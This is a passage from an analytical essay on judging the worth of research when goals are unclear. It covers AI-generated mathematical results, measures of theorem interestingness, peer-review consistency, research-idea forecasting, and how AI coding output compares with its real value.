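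How much the group can learn from evidence other than the grader's scores depends on why its objective is poorly defined. If the standard is merely unspoken, members may recognise a bad plan when they read it, so they could check some of the top-scoring plans without looking at the scores. If they disagree about what good work is, one member may think the grader has distorted a plan that another thinks is excellent. And if a plan's value depends on how people use it years later, even members who agree with each other could not yet tell whether selecting more strongly for high scores had found better plans.

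## What makes a result in mathematics worth having

A research plan can fail because it is wrong or because it is pointless, and a single score usually mixes the two. Mathematics makes it possible to separate them, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. But passing the check doesn't make a theorem worth proving. A proof of a century-old conjecture can pass, but so can a proof that 28 + 13 = 41, and a program could print such sums forever. If B proves its unusual lemma in Lean, the research group can be certain that the lemma is true and still not know whether to keep it.

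The same holds for questions. Tao (2026), a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, notes that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π. Nearly all are not worth attention, because they lead to no other questions or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying them. Tao worries that AI is using up the good problems, and compares this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water.

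### The release of 6 October 2026

Four weeks after Tao's post, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A mathematician who spent a week on each paper would need about 14 years to finish them all, so readers have to choose which ones to read.

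Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed OpenAI's figures in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly one in eleven. It fully solved 63% of those 372, about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

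For 42% of the results, OpenAI also published a complete Lean certificate, a version of the proof that a computer can check. The certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. This is easy when the statement is short and uses standard definitions, but harder when someone had to translate a page of new terminology into Lean.

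Leech and colleagues use two other figures to gauge importance, which none of these measures. The release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list that AI models ranked, and Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be "Fields Medal level".

### Lists of important problems

The top 500 comes from ProofAtlas, a website that catalogues mathematical problems. According to its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs from a pool of 1,273. The criteria are how significant a solution would be, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is, and whether it has practical uses. A statistical model combines the judgments into a ranking. Judgments from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have a weight of 1.00, while those from the Chinese models have a weight of 0.95 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek.

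ProofAtlas also recalculates the ranking 1,000 times from resampled comparisons, which shows how much a problem's rank depends on the particular comparisons the models made. Resampling can't reveal a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for problems that many web pages discuss. Fame is also one of the criteria, so a famous problem can outrank a more useful one even when the models apply the criteria correctly. Number theory and arithmetic geometry have 117 of the 500 places, and combinatorics and discrete geometry have 34, but these counts partly depend on how finely the compilers divide each field into separate problems. ProofAtlas describes the list as a model-based assessment and not an expert consensus.

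Counting how often papers mention each problem gives a ranking without asking for opinions. The method is easy to repeat, and one person's unusual taste can't skew it. But it favours large fields. Suppose one field produces 10,000 papers a year and 1% of them mention one problem, while another field produces 500 papers and 10% of them mention a different one. The first problem gets 100 mentions and the second gets 50, although the second is ten times as prominent in its own field. Authors also mention problems for many reasons, including to make their own work look relevant, and a problem without a settled name is hard to count.

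Other lists rely on human judgement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems sorted into tiers of significance, mainly according to the opinions of an editorial board of mathematicians. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. AI developers have used the list heavily because it is long and public, but a researcher quoted by Scientific American calls most of the problems isolated questions whose solutions may have no wider implications. The number of Erdős problems a model has solved is therefore a poor guide to how much it has advanced mathematics.

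All these lists contain only questions that somebody has already asked. A list from 1820 could have included the search for a formula for solving fifth-degree equations, but not group theory, which grew out of the discovery that no such formula exists. Mathematicians now use group theory far more than they ever used formulas for solving equations. Such lists also omit better definitions and clearer explanations of old theorems.

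### What mathematicians want from mathematics

The best-known argument against counting theorems is William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. For example, he thought the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem made people uneasy mostly because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and much less because they doubted it.

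His other example was his own early career, when he proved theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly, and explained so little of how he thought about them, that other mathematicians left the field. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the background they needed, and many joined in.

On Thurston's view, a release of 372 solutions could lead mathematicians to leave several fields at once, or it could give people much to learn from. Some people are already learning from it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who call the release "the beginning,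 not the completion". OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

Terence Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* lists about twenty things the phrase can mean instead of setting a single standard. They include solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining something clearly and having good taste in choosing goals. As with Kuhn's criteria for scientific theories, people can accept the whole list and still disagree about how much each item matters. Tao adds that the best work tends to be part of a larger story and to lead to more good mathematics, which is hard to recognise when someone has just finished a proof.

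Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues that mathematicians give the wrong weight to different kinds of work. His example is his own Theorem 0.5, which he regards as his second-best result and which appeared in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Proving it was easy, and so was stating it once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by others. Bessis won his reputation by using one of them to solve a well-known conjecture, but he calls himself, as the solver, a "social parasite" of himself as the writer of the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician. In the theorem economy, as he describes it, mathematicians get no credit for definitions, explaining things counts against them, and the best jobs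 go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

If Bessis is right, proving hard theorems was a proxy for contributing to understanding. It worked fairly well while only people who understood a subject deeply could prove hard theorems in it. AI weakens the link between proving theorems and understanding, much as training a model on a grader's scores weakens the link between those scores and quality.

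Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, thinks that being first was never a proxy for shared understanding, and that mathematicians who now talk about such understanding are telling a "feel-good fairy-tale". Mathematicians get jobs for completing a proof first, but only compliments for explaining one. Few have applied for a grant to make a known proof easier to follow, and they lie awake worrying that somebody else will publish first. Zibrowius describes an eminent colleague who worked through the summer holidays to publish an AI model's construction, because anyone else could get the same answer by asking the same question. He concludes that AI companies have only taken the existing culture to its extreme, and that perhaps the culture's priorities were wrong.

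Bessis and Zibrowius largely agree about what the profession rewards but disagree about whether those rewards reveal its values. Zibrowius's evidence shows what hiring committees and funding agencies act on, but committees have reasons to reward what they can check. They can establish who proved a theorem first, but would struggle to measure how much a definition has clarified other people's thinking. A profession could therefore sincerely value understanding and still reward priority. Zibrowius's remark about lost sleep is harder to explain this way because no committee is involved, though people also worry about what their careers depend on.

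*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a new rule for the rewards. When judging a paper as a human contribution, evaluators should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or a way of organising a theory. The rule applies to every paper, so evaluators don't need to detect who used AI. Guo adds that the deepest advances sometimes create a framework in which an old problem "ceases to be a problem".

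The result of the subtraction depends on when the evaluator applies the rule. Suppose a mathematician publishes a proof this year that no available tool could have found, and next year a developer releases a model that finds it in three hours. An evaluator who applies the rule after that release subtracts nearly everything, though the paper hasn't changed. The evaluator can avoid this by subtracting only what tools could do when the mathematician wrote the paper. In either case, the rule determines how much credit a person deserves, not how much the theorem is worth. Other mathematicians may use a theorem every day even if AI produced all of it and the subtraction leaves almost nothing.

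Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their significance "comes from the value we assign to them" rather than from something we can measure. For decades, mathematicians could rely on well-known hard problems to make this judgement for them. Now that machines can solve such problems on demand, deciding which questions are worth discussing becomes a central part of the job. Braverman thinks AI can help people explore and evaluate, but cannot decide what matters to them. Outsiders may accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, but he replies that nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the value of gold if someone invented alchemy.

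The gold example supports only part of Braverman's case. If alchemy made gold cheap to produce, its price would fall, but it would conduct electricity as well as before. Similarly, when proofs become easy to produce, a proof shows less about its author's skill, but the theorem remains just as useful to other mathematicians. If people could assign any value they liked, it would also be hard to explain how a community could misjudge a result, as Bessis believes his community misjudged definitions. Braverman's position is strongest on choices between goals, such as insight, applications or the enjoyment of the craft. More information about a theorem doesn't settle which of these matters most, so he is surely right that mathematicians have to decide.

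### Attempts to compute interest

An AI system that explores mathematics without a fixed problem has to decide at every step what to try next, so programmers have been writing rules for judging what is interesting since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb for modifying them and rating the results. One rule was to look at extreme cases. After AM formed the idea of a divisor, it looked for numbers with very few divisors and found the primes, which have exactly two. It later rediscovered that every number is a product of primes in only one way. But Lenat had written all the rules himself, and AM eventually ran out of interesting things to do.

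Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh compared AM with four later programs in *On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (2000). They found several recurring measures: whether examples support a conjecture, whether it is new, how surprising and how complicated it is, and how widely its concepts apply. A program can measure applicability simply by counting a concept's examples. Of the first 100 whole numbers, 25 are prime, but only one is both even and prime, so the second concept gives a program fewer examples to work with. The programmer still has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

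More recent proposals try to replace this collection with one principle, compression. Bengio and Malkin, in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), suggest that a theorem is useful to the extent that adding it to the known theorems shortens the description of everything provable. Joining a hundred theorems into one with the word "and" gains nothing, because the result takes as long to write down. But nobody can list everything provable, so in practice someone has to choose a sample of statements, and that choice again depends on a judgement about which mathematics matters.

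Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), measure how much proof mathematicians avoid by quoting a theorem. A simplified calculation shows the idea. If a theorem's statement has s symbols, its proof has p, and mathematicians need it n times, then proving it once and quoting it afterwards saves

np − (p + ns)

symbols. With a statement of 20 symbols and a proof of 2,000, the saving is 97,000 symbols if they need the theorem 50 times. If they need it only once, they lose 20 symbols by stating it separately.

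A simpler measure divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement, which gives 100 in both cases. Aksenov and colleagues, who use a ratio of this kind in *Compression is all you need* (2026), expect landmark results such as Fermat's Last Theorem to score extremely well. They also describe a theorem that defeats the measure. It is the statement that any proof of 0 = 1 in a certain formal system would have to be at least k symbols long, for some enormous number k that has a short description. The statement is tiny but would score as highly interesting, and there is another for every such k, so a system trained to maximise the ratio would have an endless supply of them. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that a better measure should also consider how useful a theorem is in building others.

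### Comparing the measures with mathematicians' choices

In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such measures on Mathlib, the main library of theorems in Lean. Mathematicians single out some of its theorems by marking them as main results, including them in lists such as "100 theorems", or giving them names. For each kind of choice, Gangloff calculated how often a measure ranked a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one from the same subfield, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

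| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All computed features together | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| AI grader that saw only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and AI grader together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The features were all available as soon as someone had proved the theorem. Adding information on how often later theorems used it improved the results by at most 0.3 percentage points. When the AI grader also saw the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that advantage to the grader's knowledge of which results people teach and celebrate. A new theorem isn't among them yet, so this knowledge should help less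 with B's lemma.

The different groups of mathematicians also wanted similar things. Gangloff fitted one set of weights for all three kinds of choice and compared it with separate weights for each. The shared weights ranked main results correctly in 75.8% of pairs, compared with 78.3% for the separate ones. They therefore kept

(75.8 − 50)/(78.3 − 50) = 91%

of the improvement over guessing, and 98% to 99% for the other two. Giving each subfield its own weights made no improvement. The shared weights favoured theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, especially proofs that drew on several subfields.

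This is more agreement than the essays by Bessis, Zibrowius and Braverman would suggest, but it concerns an easier question. People had already chosen every theorem in Mathlib as worth including, so Gangloff's methods only had to tell important theorems from ordinary useful ones. An exploring system has to choose among many similar statements, most of which nobody would want. When Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of singled-out theorems, the features ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of groups, where guessing would have managed 21%. (An earlier figure of 62% depended on the surrounding text, which people had written with the real theorem in mind.)

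Definitions, the contributions that Bessis and Guo value most, were even harder for these methods to judge than theorems. The features picked out a library's main definitions in 60.9% of pairs, and the AI grader did so in 54.9%. Later use, which had added nothing for theorems, reached 67.7%.

The graders in that study date from 2024, and stronger models may do better. But there is another reason to be cautious about using AI to grade AI-written mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting they found 18 problems, most of them taken or adapted from American school competitions. The average ratings from each of 12 language models explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's,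 so the best models matched people's ratings as well as other people did. Some of this agreement may have been easy to achieve, since one of the problems was "What is 28 + 13?"

Reasoning models also rated problems as more interesting almost exactly as they rated them more difficult. The two ratings shared at least 90% of their variation, compared with 47% for a typical person. Most models' ratings also varied much less than people's, so relying on them would hide the sort of disagreement that the research group needs to know about.

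Mishra and colleagues then had three models write problems and showed the valid ones to new participants, who rated them about 60 out of 100 on average. The models couldn't tell which of these problems people would like, even though model ratings had agreed with people's on human-written problems. The best grader's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. These were school problems, not research, but a list of AI-written theorems compiled by AI graders could have the same weakness.

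### Three verdicts on one theorem

One result from the October release shows how far the standards can diverge even when everyone accepts the facts. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width inside this range. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the theorem rules out a quarter of the range.

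The theorem implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^80 this bound is roughly 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would give roughly 10^40. The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof is 199 pages long. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little doubt that it states the theorem correctly.

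This is one of the great results in number theory if the standard is getting there first. In a reaction collected in Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens writes that he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". It is less clear who deserves the credit under that standard. Zibrowius quotes a declaration, widely endorsed by mathematicians, that results should have specific authors who take credit for them and responsibility for their correctness, but a model cannot take that responsibility.

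The result's value is more mixed by Thurston's standard. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and they quote one commentator who sees "nothing much" in it that is original. But the number theorist Frank Calegari observed that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If so, experts misunderstood some part of the problem, and finding out which part would be a real gain in understanding. A certificate cannot provide that gain, which depends on people reading the proof and explaining it to one another.

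The theorem also scored highly in October on the third standard, how much proof a theorem saves. Results that had assumed a zero-free strip no longer needed the assumption, and four other papers in the release cited the theorem. Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Anyone who needs to know where the zeta function's zeros lie can now quote this stronger theorem, which is just as short. Braverman also refers to proofs of the generalised hypothesis, which covers the L-functions. Unless those proofs rely on the October theorem, it now saves almost no proof. Its ratio of proof length to statement length hasn't changed, so it still ranks among the most interesting theorems in mathematics on the simpler compression measure.

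One verdict therefore changed completely within forty-five days, while the claim to be first was unaffected. A member of the research group who wants tools would have stopped reading the October proof on 20 November, but one who wants explanations would have a new reason to finish all 199 pages, because comparing the two proofs might show why it was possible to get halfway.

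## Whether early judgements match later value

The October theorem's usefulness as a tool depended on what someone else proved six weeks later, which no reader could have known in October. For outputs like this, the research group could write down now how good it thinks each of the assistant's suggestions is, wait, and compare those judgements with what the suggestions led to. If the suggestions it rated highly turned out no better than the rest, the group should stop relying on its early judgements.

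Predictive validity is the degree to which a score or judgement made now matches an outcome observed later. It is separate from construct validity, because a score can predict something without measuring it, as shoe size predicts children's vocabulary. The later outcome might be the result of carrying out a research idea, the number of citations a paper receives, or whether anyone uses a piece of code. Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, which is 0 if high scores are no more likely than low scores to go with good outcomes.

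### Research ideas before and after the work

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether a language model could propose research as well as experts. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each, on topics related to prompting, or better ways of instructing a model. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and picked the best. 79 experts scored proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. A language model had rewritten all the proposals in the same style, and in a small check, experts could only guess which came from AI.

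The experts gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Overall scores were closer, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) but barely with feasibility scores (0.10). The experts agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. When half of the reviewers' scores determined the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half's scores agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same calculation, agreement was 71.9% for finished papers on language models submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

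Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out one of the ideas each, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher received an idea at random from within their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

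| Average score | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63, a difference too large to put down to chance. The human ideas started behind and finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, their final lead could be chance. The AI ideas in this sample may also have started unusually high. They averaged 5.38 beforehand, while the system's own top choices averaged 4.83 in the full 2024 study, so chance in which ideas were sampled could explain up to about half a point of their drop.

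Someone choosing between individual ideas needs to know whether higher-scoring ideas turn out better, which the averages for each source don't show. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 among the AI's ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas. Neither differs reliably from zero. With 24 AI ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a strong positive link is unlikely for the AI's ideas, but a modest one is possible.

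Many reviewers had scored the proposals as if the methods would work. One expected a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simpler one or cost too much to run. Six of the AI's ideas also lost some of their appeal because the researchers replaced the expensive human evaluations they called for with automatic ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

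Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas that current systems produce. But experts also had trouble predicting which human ideas would succeed, and a better model would not necessarily make such predictions easier.

### Two committees, one paper

A panel's verdict can't predict anything very well if a second panel would often have reached a different one. The organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, measured this in 2014 by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

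*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews. The 23.0% figure counts these as agreements, and excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees from ICLR's reviews for 2017 to 2025, and one version of the simulation gives about the same disagreement rate as the 2021 experiment.

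The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. About a third of the time, even co-authors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for reviewers' strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55. If the remaining variation in those averages is random error, one committee's average scores cannot correlate with any later outcome at more than √0.55, or about 0.74.

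More agreement would raise this ceiling but might not improve the decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always rejected.

### What citations add

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the submitted papers. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

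Selection explains part of this contrast. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores and log citations were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches the data, and 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, about two standard errors below the predicted value. The reviewers probably had more trouble with strong papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the two correlations suggest.

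Newer evidence is more favourable to reviewers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations for a sample of ICLR papers. The correlation is still 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. The correlations for AI reviewers were lower, at 0.24 to 0.38. But the paper cites an earlier study of ICLR 2020 that found correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 within similar groups, so the correlation seems to depend a good deal on the year and the sample.

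Papers can gain citations by following a popular line of work as well as by starting a new one, so *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses a measure of disruptiveness based on citation patterns to look for papers that changed a field's direction. Across more than 22,000 ICLR submissions, average review scores had practically no correlation with this measure. Rejected papers were slightly more likely than accepted ones to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% compared with 9.5%). The difference is too small to suggest a strong bias against unusual work, and a very noisy measure would also produce correlations near zero. But if the measure is sound, reviewers did not favour the papers that later proved most disruptive. Early citations can undervalue such work too. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trains a model to judge papers using citations, acknowledges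 that some papers attract few citations at first and become highly influential later.

### AI forecasts of research success

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models can predict which of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, will score higher on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding related papers. The researchers argue that models need special preparation for the task, and they tested their own system partly on unpublished projects, whose results it could not have read. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for the same task on results from public leaderboards. Both papers measure success by benchmark scores,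 so even a perfect forecaster could favour ideas that only help on benchmarks.

*FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of a paper's later impact. Frontier language models could not reliably distinguish high-impact papers from ordinary ones. A method that also tracked how research topics were changing did substantially better on 3,200 papers from three fast-changing fields, and giving its signals to the language models improved their forecasts. This suggests that a paper's impact depends partly on where its field is going, which a judge who looks only at the paper will miss.

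### More code and more value

Outcomes arrive faster in software. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues or automated tools review before someone merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of one software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

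He and his colleagues found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, which was a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A steady rate of reversals is less reassuring when people check less of the code. He and colleagues also could not tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They conclude that their checks are evidence against gaming of the target but "do not show the value of the added code".

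Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effects of AI closer to the people who use software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all tools included, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% and the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, but releases, the versions they publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. The study counts the effect of autonomous agents on releases as zero, but even without those agents, commits rose by about 140%.

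Demirer and colleagues think that the human steps between writing code and releasing it limit the gains from AI. For example, if writing code is half the work of a release and AI makes that part instant, a developer can at most double the number of releases.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' apps had, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not rise either. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may lack the time to find and try them, but the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

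Demirer and colleagues also take the growing share of unnoticed apps as evidence that new apps don't serve particular users better. That doesn't quite follow. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching it would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. An app could also be very valuable to a few people who never rate it.

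### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually treat passing tests as success. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, uses automated tests to decide whether a model has fixed each of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into such projects, to review 296 pull requests by AI without knowing who had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions.

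To estimate that noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so the second review often differed from the first. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

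Some of the rejected fixes were untidy or ignored a project's conventions, but others broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can normally revise a change after comments, so METR does not claim that the models could not meet the standard. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later ones may do better.

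Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, which suggests that the tests on this benchmark were more often too lenient than too strict.

### Where later outcomes mislead

The group may have to decide before the outcome is known. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) notes that patents typically begin to cite a paper later than other papers do, and that research can influence technology without any patent citing it. If no patent cites B's lemma, the lemma may be useless, it may not have been used yet, or it may have been used without leaving a record. Both A and B will probably be obsolete by the time the group can tell.

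An outcome also has many causes. A project based on B's suggestion may succeed because the student working on it was talented enough to make almost anything work. Pull requests per developer more than doubled at the company that He and colleagues studied, but they estimated the effect of AI at about 46% after comparing each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months.

Si and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random. They also tried ideas that a group would not have chosen for itself. A group that pursues only the ideas it prefers never learns which of the others it was wrong to reject. Cortes and Lawrence could study rejected papers because many authors made theirs public anyway, but could not trace 584 of the 1,264.

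Papers can also attract citations because they have already been cited. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to the citations it already has. After many citations, every split between the two is about equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one paper has at least three times as many as the other. If one paper has a famous author and starts with two citations instead of one, it has a 75% chance of finishing ahead. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) mentions a specialised system whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.83 with citations of biomedical papers, and explains that such systems rely on the text, networks of authors or early citations. Accurate forecasts of this kind are hard to interpret, because their accuracy may come from information about who tends to get attention.

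Later outcomes are also only proxies for value. Citations do not count a paper's use in industry or its influence on public policy, and different outcomes can support different conclusions. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* ranked five ways of using AI to review papers against human scores, citations and the conference's decisions, and got a different order each time. Checking a forecast against later events also requires judgement. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) warns that a broad prediction may match many later papers while saying very little that is specific.

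### Whether independence is enough

Defenders of the approach can reply that an outcome does not have to be perfect, as long as its errors are independent of the first judgement. Random errors weaken a correlation but do not create one on average. If half of the variance in both the judgement and the outcome is random noise, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as

0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3.

If the correlation between early judgements and later value appeared as 0.3, the group would need about 85 projects for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it appeared as 0.1, the group would need about 780, which is more than a dozen people are likely to finish.

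This reply works well for experiments, because reviewers' approval doesn't make a method more accurate. It works less well for citations, because a good review can help a paper get cited. Suppose a conference accepted papers at random, and acceptance doubled a paper's readership. Accepted papers would collect more citations, and the committee would seem to have recognised quality even though it had chosen at random. The research group would make the same mistake if it gave the plans it rated highest to its best people and then took the plans' success as proof of its judgement.

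The second round of scores in the study by Si and colleagues was not fully independent either, because the reviewers came from a similar group of experts and probably shared some of the first reviewers' tastes. Shared tastes would normally raise the correlation between the two rounds, but it was close to zero. The research group can make its own test more independent by hiding its ratings from the people who carry out the suggestions and from those who judge the results. It also has to try some of the suggestions it rated poorly, so that it can compare them with its favourites.

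## Acting on an uncertain or missing objective

Checking early judgements against later outcomes may help the research group in a few years, but B needs something to aim at now. One response is to drop the stated objective and reward B for doing things nobody has done before. Another is to keep it but treat it as evidence of what the group wants, relying on it less in situations the group had not considered.

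### Searching for novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that an objective can mislead a search because the steps towards a distant goal often don't look like progress. Its example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they first have to push their fingers further in.

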